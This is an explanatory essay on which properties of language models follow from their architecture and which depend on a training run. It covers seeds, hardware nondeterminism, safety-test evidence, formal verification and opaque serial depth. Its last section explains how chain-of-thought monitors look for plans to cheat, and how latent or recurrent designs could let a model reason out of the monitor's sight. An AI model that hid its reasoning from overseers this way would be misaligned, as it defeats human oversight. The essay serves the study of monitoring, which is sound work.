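# Which Properties of an AI Model Are Guaranteed by Its Design, and Which Depend on the Training Run

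## How a language model comes to have its properties

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Its developers write the program, but training sets the numbers, called weights, that the program multiplies and adds. Training is an automated procedure that starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network predicts text well. Because the starting values are random, two models can share a design, a body of training text and every setting their developers chose, and still have different weights. Some of their properties follow from the design alone, so both models must have them, while others depend on how each training run went.

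This matters because a safety test examines one model. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every request. If the developer then trains another model in the same way, how much does the earlier result show about the new one? European regulation already relies on answers to such questions. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, a developer listing a model's risks must take into account information about similar models. The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, but a developer can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The evidence for this includes comparable benchmark scores.

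A training recipe is everything the developer specifies except the seed. It consists of the architecture, the objective, the data recipe (which sources to use and how to filter and mix them) and settings such as the number of steps. The seed is a number that fixes the randomness under the developer's control. A training run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish.

### The architecture

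In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *microgpt*, a 200-line Python program short enough to follow from beginning to end. It trains a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, to invent first names.

The architecture is the fixed computation that uses the weights. A model's input and output consist of units of text called tokens. Karpathy gave *microgpt* a vocabulary of 27 tokens, made up of the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. In large models, a token is a word or part of a word. Each token in *microgpt* becomes a list of 16 numbers that encodes the token and its position. A layer then processes these lists and returns a revised list of the same length for each position. *microgpt* has one layer. Large models have from 12 to 96 or more, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin,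 2025).

Each layer begins with attention, the only step that carries information from one position to another. From the numbers at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a short list. It compares the current position's query with the key of every available position by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A close match gives a high score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output of attention is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. With *i* for the current position, *j* for the positions it draws on and *d* for the length of a query:

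share(i, j) = softmax over j of (query_i · key_j / √d)

output_i = sum over j ≤ i of share(i, j) × value_j

Karpathy illustrates this with the name "emma". At the second "m", a trained network might compute a query that matches the keys of recent vowels. The "e" would then receive a large share of the attention, and information about it would be used to predict the next letter. *microgpt* does this four times in parallel with separate weights, and each copy is called an attention head.

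The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which keeps a position from drawing on later ones, whatever the model's weights. Without it, the model could simply copy the next word from the text during training instead of predicting it. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of exactly zero. If the third position in the example above came later than the current one, the shares would be 0.73, 0.27 and 0. *microgpt* gets the same effect more simply by processing letters one at a time, so the keys of later letters do not exist yet.

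The rest of the layer works on each position separately. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces the negative ones with zero and reduces the list back to 16. After the last layer, one more multiplication produces 27 scores, and softmax turns these into a probability for each possible next token.

The developer chooses everything described so far. These choices set the number of weights at 4,192: 1,024 in attention, 2,048 in the step that follows it, and 1,120 in the tables that translate tokens and positions into numbers and back. They do not determine the values of those weights. A weight setting is one complete assignment of values, and the architecture allows an enormous number of them.

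### Random starting weights

Before training, *microgpt* draws each of its 4,192 weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.08. Karpathy chose the curve and its width, but the individual values are left to chance. If all the weights in a layer started equal, its units would compute the same thing, receive the same adjustments and stay identical throughout training. Random starting weights prevent this, and they also influence which unit later takes on which function.

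### Pretraining

The main phase of training is pretraining, which trains the network to predict the next token. The loss measures how badly the network does this. At each position it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An untrained *microgpt* spreads its probability about evenly over 27 tokens, so its loss is about log 27, or about 3.3.

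At each step the program takes one name and averages the loss over its letters. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. These moves shrink steadily over the run, and after 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37. That corresponds to a typical probability of 9 percent for the correct letter, compared with 4 percent if the model gave every letter the same probability.

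The developer chooses the objective, the update rule, the number of steps and the data recipe. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a recipe for large open models that uses mainly web snapshots from the nonprofit Common Crawl. Developers add curated sources such as Wikipedia and books, remove duplicates, and filter out low-quality and toxic text.

The order of the training data is random. *microgpt* shuffles about 32,000 names and then trains on one per step for 1,000 steps, so the shuffle determines which 3 percent or so of the list a run covers. Order would still matter if every run covered the whole list, because each gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier names have already changed.

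Pretraining produces the base model, whose loss reflects only the kind of text it trained on. Inputs that resemble this text are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it in some relevant way are out-of-distribution. The network returns probabilities for both, but training corrected it only on in-distribution inputs. For example, *microgpt* stores 16 numbers for each of 16 positions, and only a name of at least fifteen letters reaches the last position. If the shuffle puts no such name among the first 1,000, which are the ones the model trains on, the gradient for those 16 numbers is zero at every step, and they keep their initial random values. The model's prediction after a fifteen-letter input then depends partly on those random values, which the training loss does not reflect. Jurafsky and Martin note a milder form of this problem in larger models that store positions the same way,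 where positions near the length limit occur less often in the data and their numbers may be poorly trained.

Training also creates circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Jurafsky and Martin describe attention heads that connect a direct object to its verb, and others that connect a word such as "her" to the earlier "she" it refers to. The developer includes attention heads in the design without assigning them these functions, which come from the weights learned in training.

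### Post-training

*microgpt* stops at the base model, which is enough for inventing names. A large base model continues text, which differs from answering a request. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only on the response. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and the updates make that response more probable and the other less probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics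 problems. The model produces answers, a program checks them, and the updates reinforce whatever led to correct ones.

The developer selects the examples, the criteria for preferring one response to another, and the rewards. The order of the examples is again random. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its practice answers by random sampling. An answer that is never sampled can't earn a reward, so chance has some influence on which behaviours training strengthens. The seed that controls this randomness is called the post-training seed.

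Post-training starts from the base model's weights. If a developer repeats it several times from one base model, the resulting assistants will share everything that chance determined during pretraining. Repeating the whole training process from new random weights is a stricter test. If several models "trained the same way" all refuse some request, that is much weaker evidence about the training method if they share a base model.

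### Producing an answer

Once the developer deploys the model, its weights stay fixed. It can still give different answers to the same question, because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The model computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including the token it just picked, so a single early pick can change the whole answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable token. The prompt also affects the answer without changing the weights, so the model doesn't retain what it picked up from a conversation after the conversation ends.

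Different answers to the same question are therefore poor evidence that two models differ. If a model refuses a certain request 95 percent of the time, two independent answers from it will disagree in 9.5 percent of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A tester who puts such requests once to an old model and once to its successor will see them disagree at about this rate even if the two models are identical. The tester can distinguish a real difference between the models from this random variation only by sampling each model repeatedly.

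Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all of the variation. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A provider's servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions. The company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the same model can give different answers to identical requests at temperature zero mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies (reported in Willison, 2025).

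### Separating the sources of variation

During training, rounding differences have a lasting effect because they enter the weights. Graphics processors (GPUs) perform many operations at once and do not always combine the results in the same order, which can change the rounding. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) points out that two runs with the same starting weights and the same sequence of data would produce identical models without this hardware effect, but can produce different ones with it. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) treats the effect as a separate source of variation, alongside initialization and data order, on both GPUs and Google's TPU chips. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) distinguishes algorithmic sources of variation, which developers introduce on purpose because randomness helps training, from implementation sources,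 which come with the hardware.

A seed controls only the algorithmic sources of randomness. In *microgpt*, one line of code sets the seed to 42, as the annotated version *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy* shows. The shuffle, the starting weights and the letters drawn at the end all come from the same stream of random numbers, so a new seed changes all of them together. A single seed is fine for a demonstration, but researchers who want to find out which source caused a difference assign a separate seed to each. The procedure in Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) is to hold every seed constant except one, train a model with each of many values of that seed (100, say), and measure how much the models differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) does the same with image classifiers, whose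 training also involves small random changes to the pictures, such as flips and crops.

Hardware only partly fits this scheme. Summers and Dinneen observe that a researcher cannot seed the low-level operations of a GPU library and can only switch off their nondeterministic behaviour. Doing so slowed the operations by about 15 percent in the library they used.

Such experiments are expensive for language models because each new pretraining seed requires another pretraining run, though *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most commercial models come from a single run, so their developers have seen only one result of the recipe.

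### Capability and disposition

Safety tests also cover two different kinds of property, capabilities and dispositions. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program, while a disposition is something it tends to do, such as declining to exploit the flaw. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce a worse one because it favours workers of a certain age or gender.

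They also put the difference in mathematical form. For a capability, more is never worse. If θ is the model's level of ability and b the difficulty of a task, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply success rises once ability passes difficulty. A disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A very cautious model takes the $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both do worse than a model in between. To capture this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a curve that rises at a lower limit l by one that falls at an upper limit u:

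P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Capabilities and dispositions also require different evidence. One success is enough to establish a capability, if luck is an unlikely explanation. A failure is less conclusive, because the model may have the ability but not have used it. A disposition is the rate at which a model behaves a certain way over some range of inputs, so a hundred refusals in a row are good evidence about similar requests but much weaker evidence about out-of-distribution ones.

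A model can pass a safety test for writing attack code either because it can't write any that works or because it can but refuses. If it can't, a successor trained for longer may fail the test even though its disposition hasn't changed. If it refuses, the result carries over to a successor only if post-training produces the same refusal again, starting from different weights and with different random draws.

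## Five strengths of claim about a trained model

A finding about one model applies to another only if the claim behind it covers both. In *microgpt*, the causal mask hides later letters in every copy of the program, trained or untrained, because it doesn't depend on the values of the 4,192 weights. The loss of about 2.37 after 1,000 steps comes from one run, and another seed would give a somewhat different figure. The other three strengths of claim fall between these two.

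In the table, P(w) means the model with weights w has a certain property, ∀ means "for all", L is the training loss, and w(s) denotes the weights a training recipe produces from seed s. Here s also includes rounding effects on the hardware.

| Claim | In symbols | In words | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural guarantee | ∀ w: P(w) | Every weight setting has the property | One weight setting without it |
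| Initialization property | Pr[P(w)] = 1 for random initial w | Almost all random starting weights have it | Untrained networks without it |
| Optimum property | ∀ w that minimize L: P(w) | Every exact minimizer of the objective has it | One exact minimizer without it |
| Recipe-level regularity | Pr[P(w(s))] ≥ q for random s | At least a share q of the recipe's seeds produce it | Retraining with new seeds, if too many runs lack it |
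| Single-run claim | P(w(s)) for one s | The model from this run has it | A failed test of this model |

A single-run claim leaves open whether other runs would have the same property. If retraining shows that only some runs have it, the property is run-specific.

Besides the causal mask, architectural guarantees include limits on opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as written text. An initialization property allows exceptions if a random draw has zero probability of landing on them. The architecture of *microgpt* allows two weights to be exactly equal, but two draws from a continuous bell curve match with probability zero. Injectivity, the claim that different prompts leave a transformer in different internal states, allows the same kind of exception. On a real computer, the probability of an exception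 also depends on the number format. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 values, and *microgpt*'s 4,192 weights form about 8.8 million pairs, so storing them in 16 bits would produce at least 134 equal pairs on average.

Calibration is an optimum property. On text like its training data, an ideally trained model is right 70 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 percent. A claim about a recipe-level regularity needs to state the share of seeds it covers, because "nearly every run" could mean 90 percent or 99.9 percent, and the higher figure takes far more evidence to support.

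### Which claims imply which

An architectural guarantee implies the other four claims because it holds for all weight settings, including starting weights, minimizers and the results of training runs. The other four do not generally imply one another, except that a regularity with q = 1 implies the claim about this run because it covers every run.

Properties a model has at initialization can disappear in training. Almost any untrained *microgpt* gives the 27 tokens roughly equal probability, but after 1,000 training steps it no longer does.

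An optimum property need not appear in real runs either, because training may stop short of the optimum. *microgpt* stops training after about 3 percent of its names. There may not even be an optimum. Suppose that one opening in the training text always has the same continuation. The loss there keeps falling as the probability of that continuation approaches 1, but softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only if some score is infinite. A network that can always push the scores further apart can always lower its loss, so no weight setting is an exact minimizer. "Every minimizer has the property" is then true of any property, so it is no use to a developer. A more useful claim would cover all models whose loss is close to its lower limit. It needs a separate proof, because a property that holds in the limit, such as giving the continuation a probability of exactly 1, can fail at every weight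 setting on the way there.

### Why passing every test does not establish a guarantee

Suppose researchers train ten models with different seeds and find a property in all ten. Even if 26 percent of seeds produced models without it, this result would occur 5 percent of the time (0.74^10). To claim with the usual 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of seeds produce the property, they would need 59 successes and no failures. Refuting that claim can take fewer runs, because if the true share were 95 percent, three or more failures in ten runs would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

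Even a thousand successful runs would not show that the architecture guarantees a property, because training reaches only a small and unrepresentative part of the possible weight settings. For example, every competently trained *microgpt* will presumably prefer common letter sequences to rare ones, but reversing the sign of every weight in its final multiplication makes the most probable letter the least probable. That single counterexample shows that the architecture does not guarantee the preference. This matters in practice when users can download a model's weights, because they can fine-tune or edit the model into a state that no run of the original recipe would produce.

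Tests also cover only some inputs. The property P usually contains a "for all" of its own, as in "refuses every request for attack code", and a tester can rarely check every case. Even *microgpt*, with 27 tokens and 16 positions, has about 8 × 10^22 possible full-length inputs. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI* that an evaluation samples answers to a finite set of prompts. Any problem it finds is real, but a clean result gives little confidence about other prompts. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the untested conditions.

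*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that users circumvented ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. It also discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and suggests that the car's failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. The test supports that conclusion only weakly, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37 percent chance of passing. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

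A proof avoids these limits by reasoning from the design. For example, the proof that the causal mask hides later positions holds for any weights and any text, so it doesn't require testing samples of them.

### Outputs that training cannot make impossible

The architecture also guarantees that every token has a probability above zero for any finite weights. Finite weights give each token a finite score, and softmax raises e to the power of that score, which always gives a positive number. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text of finite length also has a probability above zero. If a model samples from all its tokens, training can make a forbidden answer less likely but not impossible, so the architecture can't guarantee refusal.

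A probability above zero may still be negligible. A token whose score is 20 below the highest one has a probability of at most about two in a billion, and an answer that required a hundred such tokens in a row would never occur in practice. But a harmful answer may need only one unlikely token at the start, such as a word of agreement, after which the rest becomes likely. If that token has a probability of one in a million, a service that handles a billion such requests will produce it about a thousand times.

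The program that runs the model can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Under truncated sampling, it discards all but the most probable tokens before it draws one. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, keeping two tokens changes these to 0.57 and 0.43 and gives every other token zero. Training and truncation together can thus rule out a particular answer to one prompt, but another prompt may still raise the discarded token into the top two. A developer can instead ban a token by setting its score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does with attention scores. The ban holds for all weights and prompts, but it covers only that token, and the model may express the same meaning with others.

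Rounding also produces zeros. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top one gets a probability of exactly zero. In the 16-bit format known as half precision, a gap of about 17.3 is enough. The guarantee of positive probability therefore holds for the mathematical model but can fail for the program that implements it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says more generally that conclusions based on treating a computer's numbers as real numbers do not apply to actual networks.

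### Shift-equivariance in image networks

With image classifiers, researchers long credited a whole architecture with a guarantee that only some of its parts provide. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of a picture. If the picture moves three pixels to the right, the filter's output moves three pixels to the right as well. This property is called shift-equivariance:

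f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x))

A single convolutional layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts under every weight setting, except at the picture's edges. But convolutional networks also contain downsampling steps, which shrink the picture, for instance by keeping every second value. Keeping the first, third and fifth values of the row 0 0 1 0 0 0 gives 0 1 0. If the row is shifted one place to the right, to 0 0 0 1 0 0, the same step gives 0 0 0, and the feature is lost. A shift of two places would have preserved it, so one such step leaves the network equivariant only to even shifts, and five in succession leave it equivariant only to shifts in multiples of 32 pixels.

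The underlying effect is aliasing, in which sampling at too few points makes a fine pattern look like a coarser one. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows how aliasing breaks equivariance. With eight sample points, a wave that repeats six times across the picture looks the same as one that repeats twice and runs the other way. Moving the sampled picture then changes this wave as if the original had moved a third as far in the opposite direction.

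By 2022, researchers had known of the problem for several years. Gruver and colleagues cite Azulay and Weiss (2018) among those who found that small changes to a picture can change a network's output dramatically. Zhang (2019) traced inconsistent outputs for shifted pictures to downsampling and added a blur before that step to remove fine patterns. Karras and colleagues (2021) found that aliasing also arises in the simple functions applied to each value between layers, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

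Gruver and colleagues then compared hundreds of trained models, including vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them with attention. This architecture does not enforce shift-equivariance. The researchers calculated how fast each model's output departs from equivariance as a picture starts to shift. This rate is zero for a perfectly equivariant model. After training, the transformers were often more equivariant than the convolutional networks. Larger and more accurate models also tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture.

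The design of the convolutional networks therefore guaranteed less than many people supposed, while training gave the transformers approximate equivariance, which their design did not guarantee. The survey does not show that this is a recipe-level regularity. Showing that would require retraining the same recipes with new seeds. Learned equivariance may also weaken on unfamiliar inputs. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) note in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that earlier work found errors from incompletely learned equivariance on inputs further from the training distribution. Developers may accept this risk because networks that learn the symmetry can outperform networks that have it built in, given the same amount of computing.

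Schlesinger and colleagues also show that the 2022 measure can miss equivariance. A researcher using it must specify in advance how the output should change when the input does, and a wrong choice makes an exactly equivariant network appear to fail. Schlesinger and colleagues instead check whether the output for the original picture and the output for the transformed one determine each other. If they don't, the network isn't equivariant, but passing the check doesn't prove that it is. They tested an edge-detecting filter on all 65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of four by four pixels. On a scale where 1 means that the two outputs determine each other completely, the filter scored 0.195 for quarter turns and 1 for half turns, which only reverse the sign of its output. The criticism matters less for the comparison of shifted photographs, because a classifier's final scores should stay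 the same.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The guarantees discussed so far concern a network's own computation. Safety also depends on what happens in the world when someone acts on the output. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with a quantitative guarantee about such effects. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In its strictest form, with M for the set of worlds that the model allows:

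∀ m in M: the system's effects in m satisfy the specification

The "for all" here ranges over possible worlds instead of weights. A proof about one trained network is still a single-run claim in the table's terms, and retraining would require a new proof. But the verifier can also check each output before it takes effect, an arrangement Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper. The guarantee then holds for any weights, because no output takes effect without a valid proof.

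Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by the safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, and they consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. At that level, the verifier can measure how much of the range of possible cases it has not yet covered. They also show that if the world model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000.

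Critics object that nobody can supply the components for open-ended domains. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but the proof covered programming errors, not the landing. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software. A chatbot is harder still, because proving that an answer will not spread misinformation would require a model of everyone who might read, repost or quote it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the framework only moves the problem, since the developer must now show that the world model matches the world.

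Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this, and use the example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice to show how hard a specification can be to write. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow for a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must then establish safety for each. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

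The last of these points is correct, but stating an assumption does not make it true. The argument from dangerous systems shows at most that accurate prediction is possible, perhaps only by a model too complex for people to check. A proof that allows for many human behaviours relies on weaker assumptions but is harder to obtain, because almost no text is provably harmless if readers might do anything with it. The reply is more convincing for narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, a requirement far easier to define than being unable to make anything harmful.

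AI systems can help with the proofs, but writing the specifications remains difficult. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers 38 studies of formal verification for plans made by language-model agents. When researchers translate instructions from ordinary language into formal specifications, the specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a valid proof may give false assurance.

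The British research programme for which Dalrymple wrote *Safeguarded AI* has since changed course. Its funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), dropped a plan to train specialised AI systems for the approach because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA decided instead to broaden the programme's verification tools from the control of physical systems such as power grids to a wider range of uses, including software and hardware. In a revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann makes cybersecurity the first application and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. One precedent in software is seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers in a US defence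 programme. Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce the work of producing such proofs, and people would then need to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

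## How architecture limits unwritten reasoning

A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce a token. This limit has the clearest bearing on safety of all the architectural guarantees, which hold for every weight setting. Many current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a task. If a long calculation has to go through the text, a monitor has some chance of noticing it.

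### Why long calculations pass through text

To produce a token, a transformer runs the text so far through its layers once, from first to last, in a forward pass. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. Layer 3, for example, computes its keys and values from layer 2's output at each position. The results of higher layers can reach layer 1 only through the sampled token, which is added to the text and processed in the next pass.

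Programs that run large models usually store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid computing them again. This saves time but does not give information a new path through the model. At the newest position, layer 3 can use the keys and values stored for layer 3 at earlier positions, but layer 1 cannot.

Suppose a model has 4 layers, each able to do one step that depends on the result of the step before, and a problem takes 20 such steps. After step 4 the calculation has reached the top layer. Step 5 has to wait for a later pass, which receives the result of step 4 through a token. The whole problem therefore takes at least 5 forward passes, linked by 4 sampled tokens. A longer prompt doesn't reduce this number, because it adds positions that work side by side and leaves the number of layers at 4. For n dependent steps and L layers:

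sampled tokens needed ≥ ⌈n / L⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. The true number may be higher. One token can distinguish only as many results as the vocabulary has entries, 27 in the case of *microgpt*, so a more complicated intermediate result takes several tokens.

The limit applies to the shortest chain of dependent steps that solves a task, which can be shorter than the chain people normally use. A person who adds 16 numbers one after another does 15 additions, each of which depends on the last. A network can instead add the numbers in pairs to get 8 sums, then pair those to get 4, then 2, then 1. That takes four rounds, so the 4-layer model could do it without writing out any intermediate sums.

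For most tasks, nobody has proved how short that chain can be. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note that under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve efficiently can't be solved with a short chain. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. So although the limit on a transformer's depth is a proven fact about the architecture, the claim that a particular task requires written reasoning usually depends on a conjecture.

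### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough measure of depth, because designers have no agreed definition of a layer and an attention step involves more work than a single multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a measure from complexity theory instead. They break the computation into a diagram of simple operations called gates. (Computer scientists call such a diagram a circuit, which is a different sense from the learned circuits inside a network.) A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a diagram is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. For a network that computes the function f with weights θ:

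Depth(f_θ) = min over diagrams C that compute f_θ of (longest path in C)

The minimum covers only diagrams whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input could replace a long calculation and make it look shallow.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can interpret. In a standard language model these are the tokens of the prompt and the output. Each marked point u is then a function f^u of the marked points that feed into it, with nothing readable in between. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any of these functions:

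opaque serial depth = max over marked points u of Depth(f^u_θ)

Finding the minimum is probably intractable for a large network. But any diagram that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own program already provides such a diagram. Only operations with many inputs need adjusting. A gate takes at most two inputs, so adding n numbers counts as a tree with ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels, like the paired additions above.

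The method gives a bound of 13 for the step after attention in *microgpt*, where a list of 16 numbers grows to 64 and shrinks back to 16. The expansion takes one multiplication and four levels of addition, replacing negative numbers with zero takes one gate, and the reduction takes one multiplication and six levels of addition (1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 6 = 13). The bound depends only on the sizes of the lists, so it holds for any weights, and a developer can calculate it before training. The true minimum may be lower for particular weights. If they were all zero, for example, the output would be constant and need no calculation.

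Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with T for the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Longer text raises the bound slightly because attention adds up contributions from every position, and a longer sum needs a taller tree of additions. Doubling the text adds 20 gates to the bound for the largest model. The figures count operations as small as one addition, so 11,662 gates correspond to far fewer steps of what a person would call reasoning.

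Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours. The researchers also released a program that does it in seconds, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 percent higher because it misses some ways of merging operations. They used it to examine a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many alternative versions of the step that follows attention, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 28 layers and 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. The program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth.

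That conclusion rests on one comparison between two models that also differ in other ways, and a lower upper bound on depth does not prove that the depth itself is lower. Later figures calculated with the same program point in the opposite direction. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name indicates a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active weights, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Whether using experts lowers depth in general remains open.

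### Designs that weaken the limit

The limit depends on tokens being the only way back to the first layer. Some designs add another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how fast the bound can grow in each case, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the list of numbers at each position and K the number of unwritten reasoning steps:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
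|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory of internal states | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each position to the next within the same layer. This lets a calculation continue across positions without using up layers, so a 4-layer network reading 1,000 tokens could in principle do a chain of about 1,000 dependent steps. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back into the first layer without choosing a token. The 4-layer model from the earlier example could then do all 20 steps in five passes and write nothing until the end. A memory that stores internal states between conversations removes the limit, because the model can retrieve an old result, work on it further and store it again.

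The 20 steps would also fit into a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before each token. Five loops through 4 layers are enough. The architecture still sets a limit, which is proportional to the number of loops. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text in one proposed variant, where the loops share their stored keys and values. This sharing lets an early loop at a new position use what a late loop computed at a previous position.

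Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, normally carries an unreadable state from token to token. But a computer could get the same results in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth, much as it can sum a list by adding numbers in pairs. Because depth is defined by the shallowest diagram that computes the function, Sheffield and colleagues classify Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

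These distinctions became a public issue in September 2026, when *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information) reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's new model, Astra, would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and a co-author of Sheffield's, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

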